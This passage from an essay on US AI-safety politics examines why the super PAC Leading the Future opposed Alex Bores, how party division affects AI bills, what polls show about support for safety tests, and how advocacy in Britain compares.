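Leading the Future's choice of Bores as a target suggests that it was fighting laws rather than talk of extinction. Plenty of people had talked about extinction more loudly than Bores, but he had passed a bill that would bind developers. UA.News says the committees mainly disagree about whether a single federal system should override state laws. A company with offices in every state would care about that even if no one had ever mentioned superintelligence.

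Leading the Future's public messages avoided the argument about catastrophe. In September its co-strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "embracing innovation" and of responsible policies to protect workers, families and communities, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. An advocate who starts from jobs would use some of the same words. If she says only that AI policy should protect workers, the group can agree with her and still oppose her bill.

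Some evidence points the other way. In January the group's leaders warned lawmakers against being distracted by "demagoguery", so they had noticed the rhetoric and disliked it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told Wired that the group meant to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety at all. Such intimidation would discourage speeches as well as bills.

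But candidates who used alarming words didn't always lose Leading the Future's support. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and he called for federal guardrails. The group may have funded his campaign before it knew what he would say, as it seems to have done with Donalds, on whom it spent more than $2 million. Even so, these cases make it hard to believe that softer language would have prevented opposition. Companies that would have to obey a binding law will probably fight an advocate who wants one, whether she calls their plan reckless or merely premature.

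### Remedies for party division

Party division matters because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made this point after the election, when he told supporters of regulation to seek a broad coalition. He has an interest in their failing, but he is right about the votes. Because 41 senators can block a bill, a cause that only one party supports will usually lose.

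Some advocates therefore propose staying out of unrelated causes. The AP-NORC poll helps show which ones are risky. Republicans and Democrats gave similar priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers, but Democrats cared more about minimising environmental harm and Republicans cared more about competing with China. An advocate concerned mainly with superintelligence can leave out data centres' water use with little harm to her argument, and she avoids sounding like a Democrat. She will lose some potential support, because opponents of data centres are already organised and angry, many of them about water. She could still work with them on a particular bill without adopting their whole programme.

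The climate research most strongly supports using messengers from both parties. If Republican voters had often heard about global warming from Republicans they admired, people's views on it would have been less tied to their party. Some Republicans could be messengers on AI. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. A voter who trusts her learns that a Republican can worry about AI risks. But recruiting Republican messengers will be slow, because several of the Republicans Public First backed lost in November, leaving fewer in Congress, and those who remain may have to contradict Trump.

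Attacking opponents in both parties also helps. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, and both lost. Voters would find it hard to describe that group as an arm of either party.

Asking for specific measures works well with voters. The AI Policy Institute says that the size of the majority for oversight depends on the question, but 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. Support for a ban depends more on the alternative. People preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners could truthfully quote the 63% and opponents the 21%, so campaigners should quote both. Specific measures don't calm the industry, however, because companies can see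 exactly what to oppose. MIRI's worry also still applies, because a popular safety test may do nothing about a model that a company never releases.

Using the polls to tell each party what it likes is also dangerous for advocates, whose main asset is that people believe them. Republicans were keener than Democrats on export controls, by 72% to 61%, and Democrats were keener on coordinating with allies, by 55% to 49%. Tailoring a message to each party is normal in American politics. Leading the Future, for example, has one arm for each party. But if an advocate tells Republicans that a law will help America win the race and tells Democrats that it will end the race, somebody will eventually compare the recordings and expose the contradiction.

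An advocate can vary her speech while keeping the same message for all audiences. She can open with national-security testing for a Republican and with workers for a Democrat, as long as she gives both her actual reason: "OpenAI is trying to build AI that outperforms every human, and nobody knows how to control it." A good check is whether she would be comfortable with the two of them comparing what she told them.

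### Britain

García Martínez reports little difference between the parties in her meetings with British politicians, and the public record is mostly consistent with this. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Plaid Cymru politicians have all taken up the issue in Parliament. A Labour government rejected a ban on superintelligence, so the main disagreement has been between ministers and other politicians, including some in the ministers' own party.

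This shows that plain talk about extinction doesn't have to divide parties, but it doesn't establish that the same words would be politically safe in Washington. The politicians met García Martínez in private, where they had no audience to impress. AI has not yet decided a British election. British law also limits what outside groups may spend on campaigns, so an MP who signs needn't fear an $8 million campaign against her.
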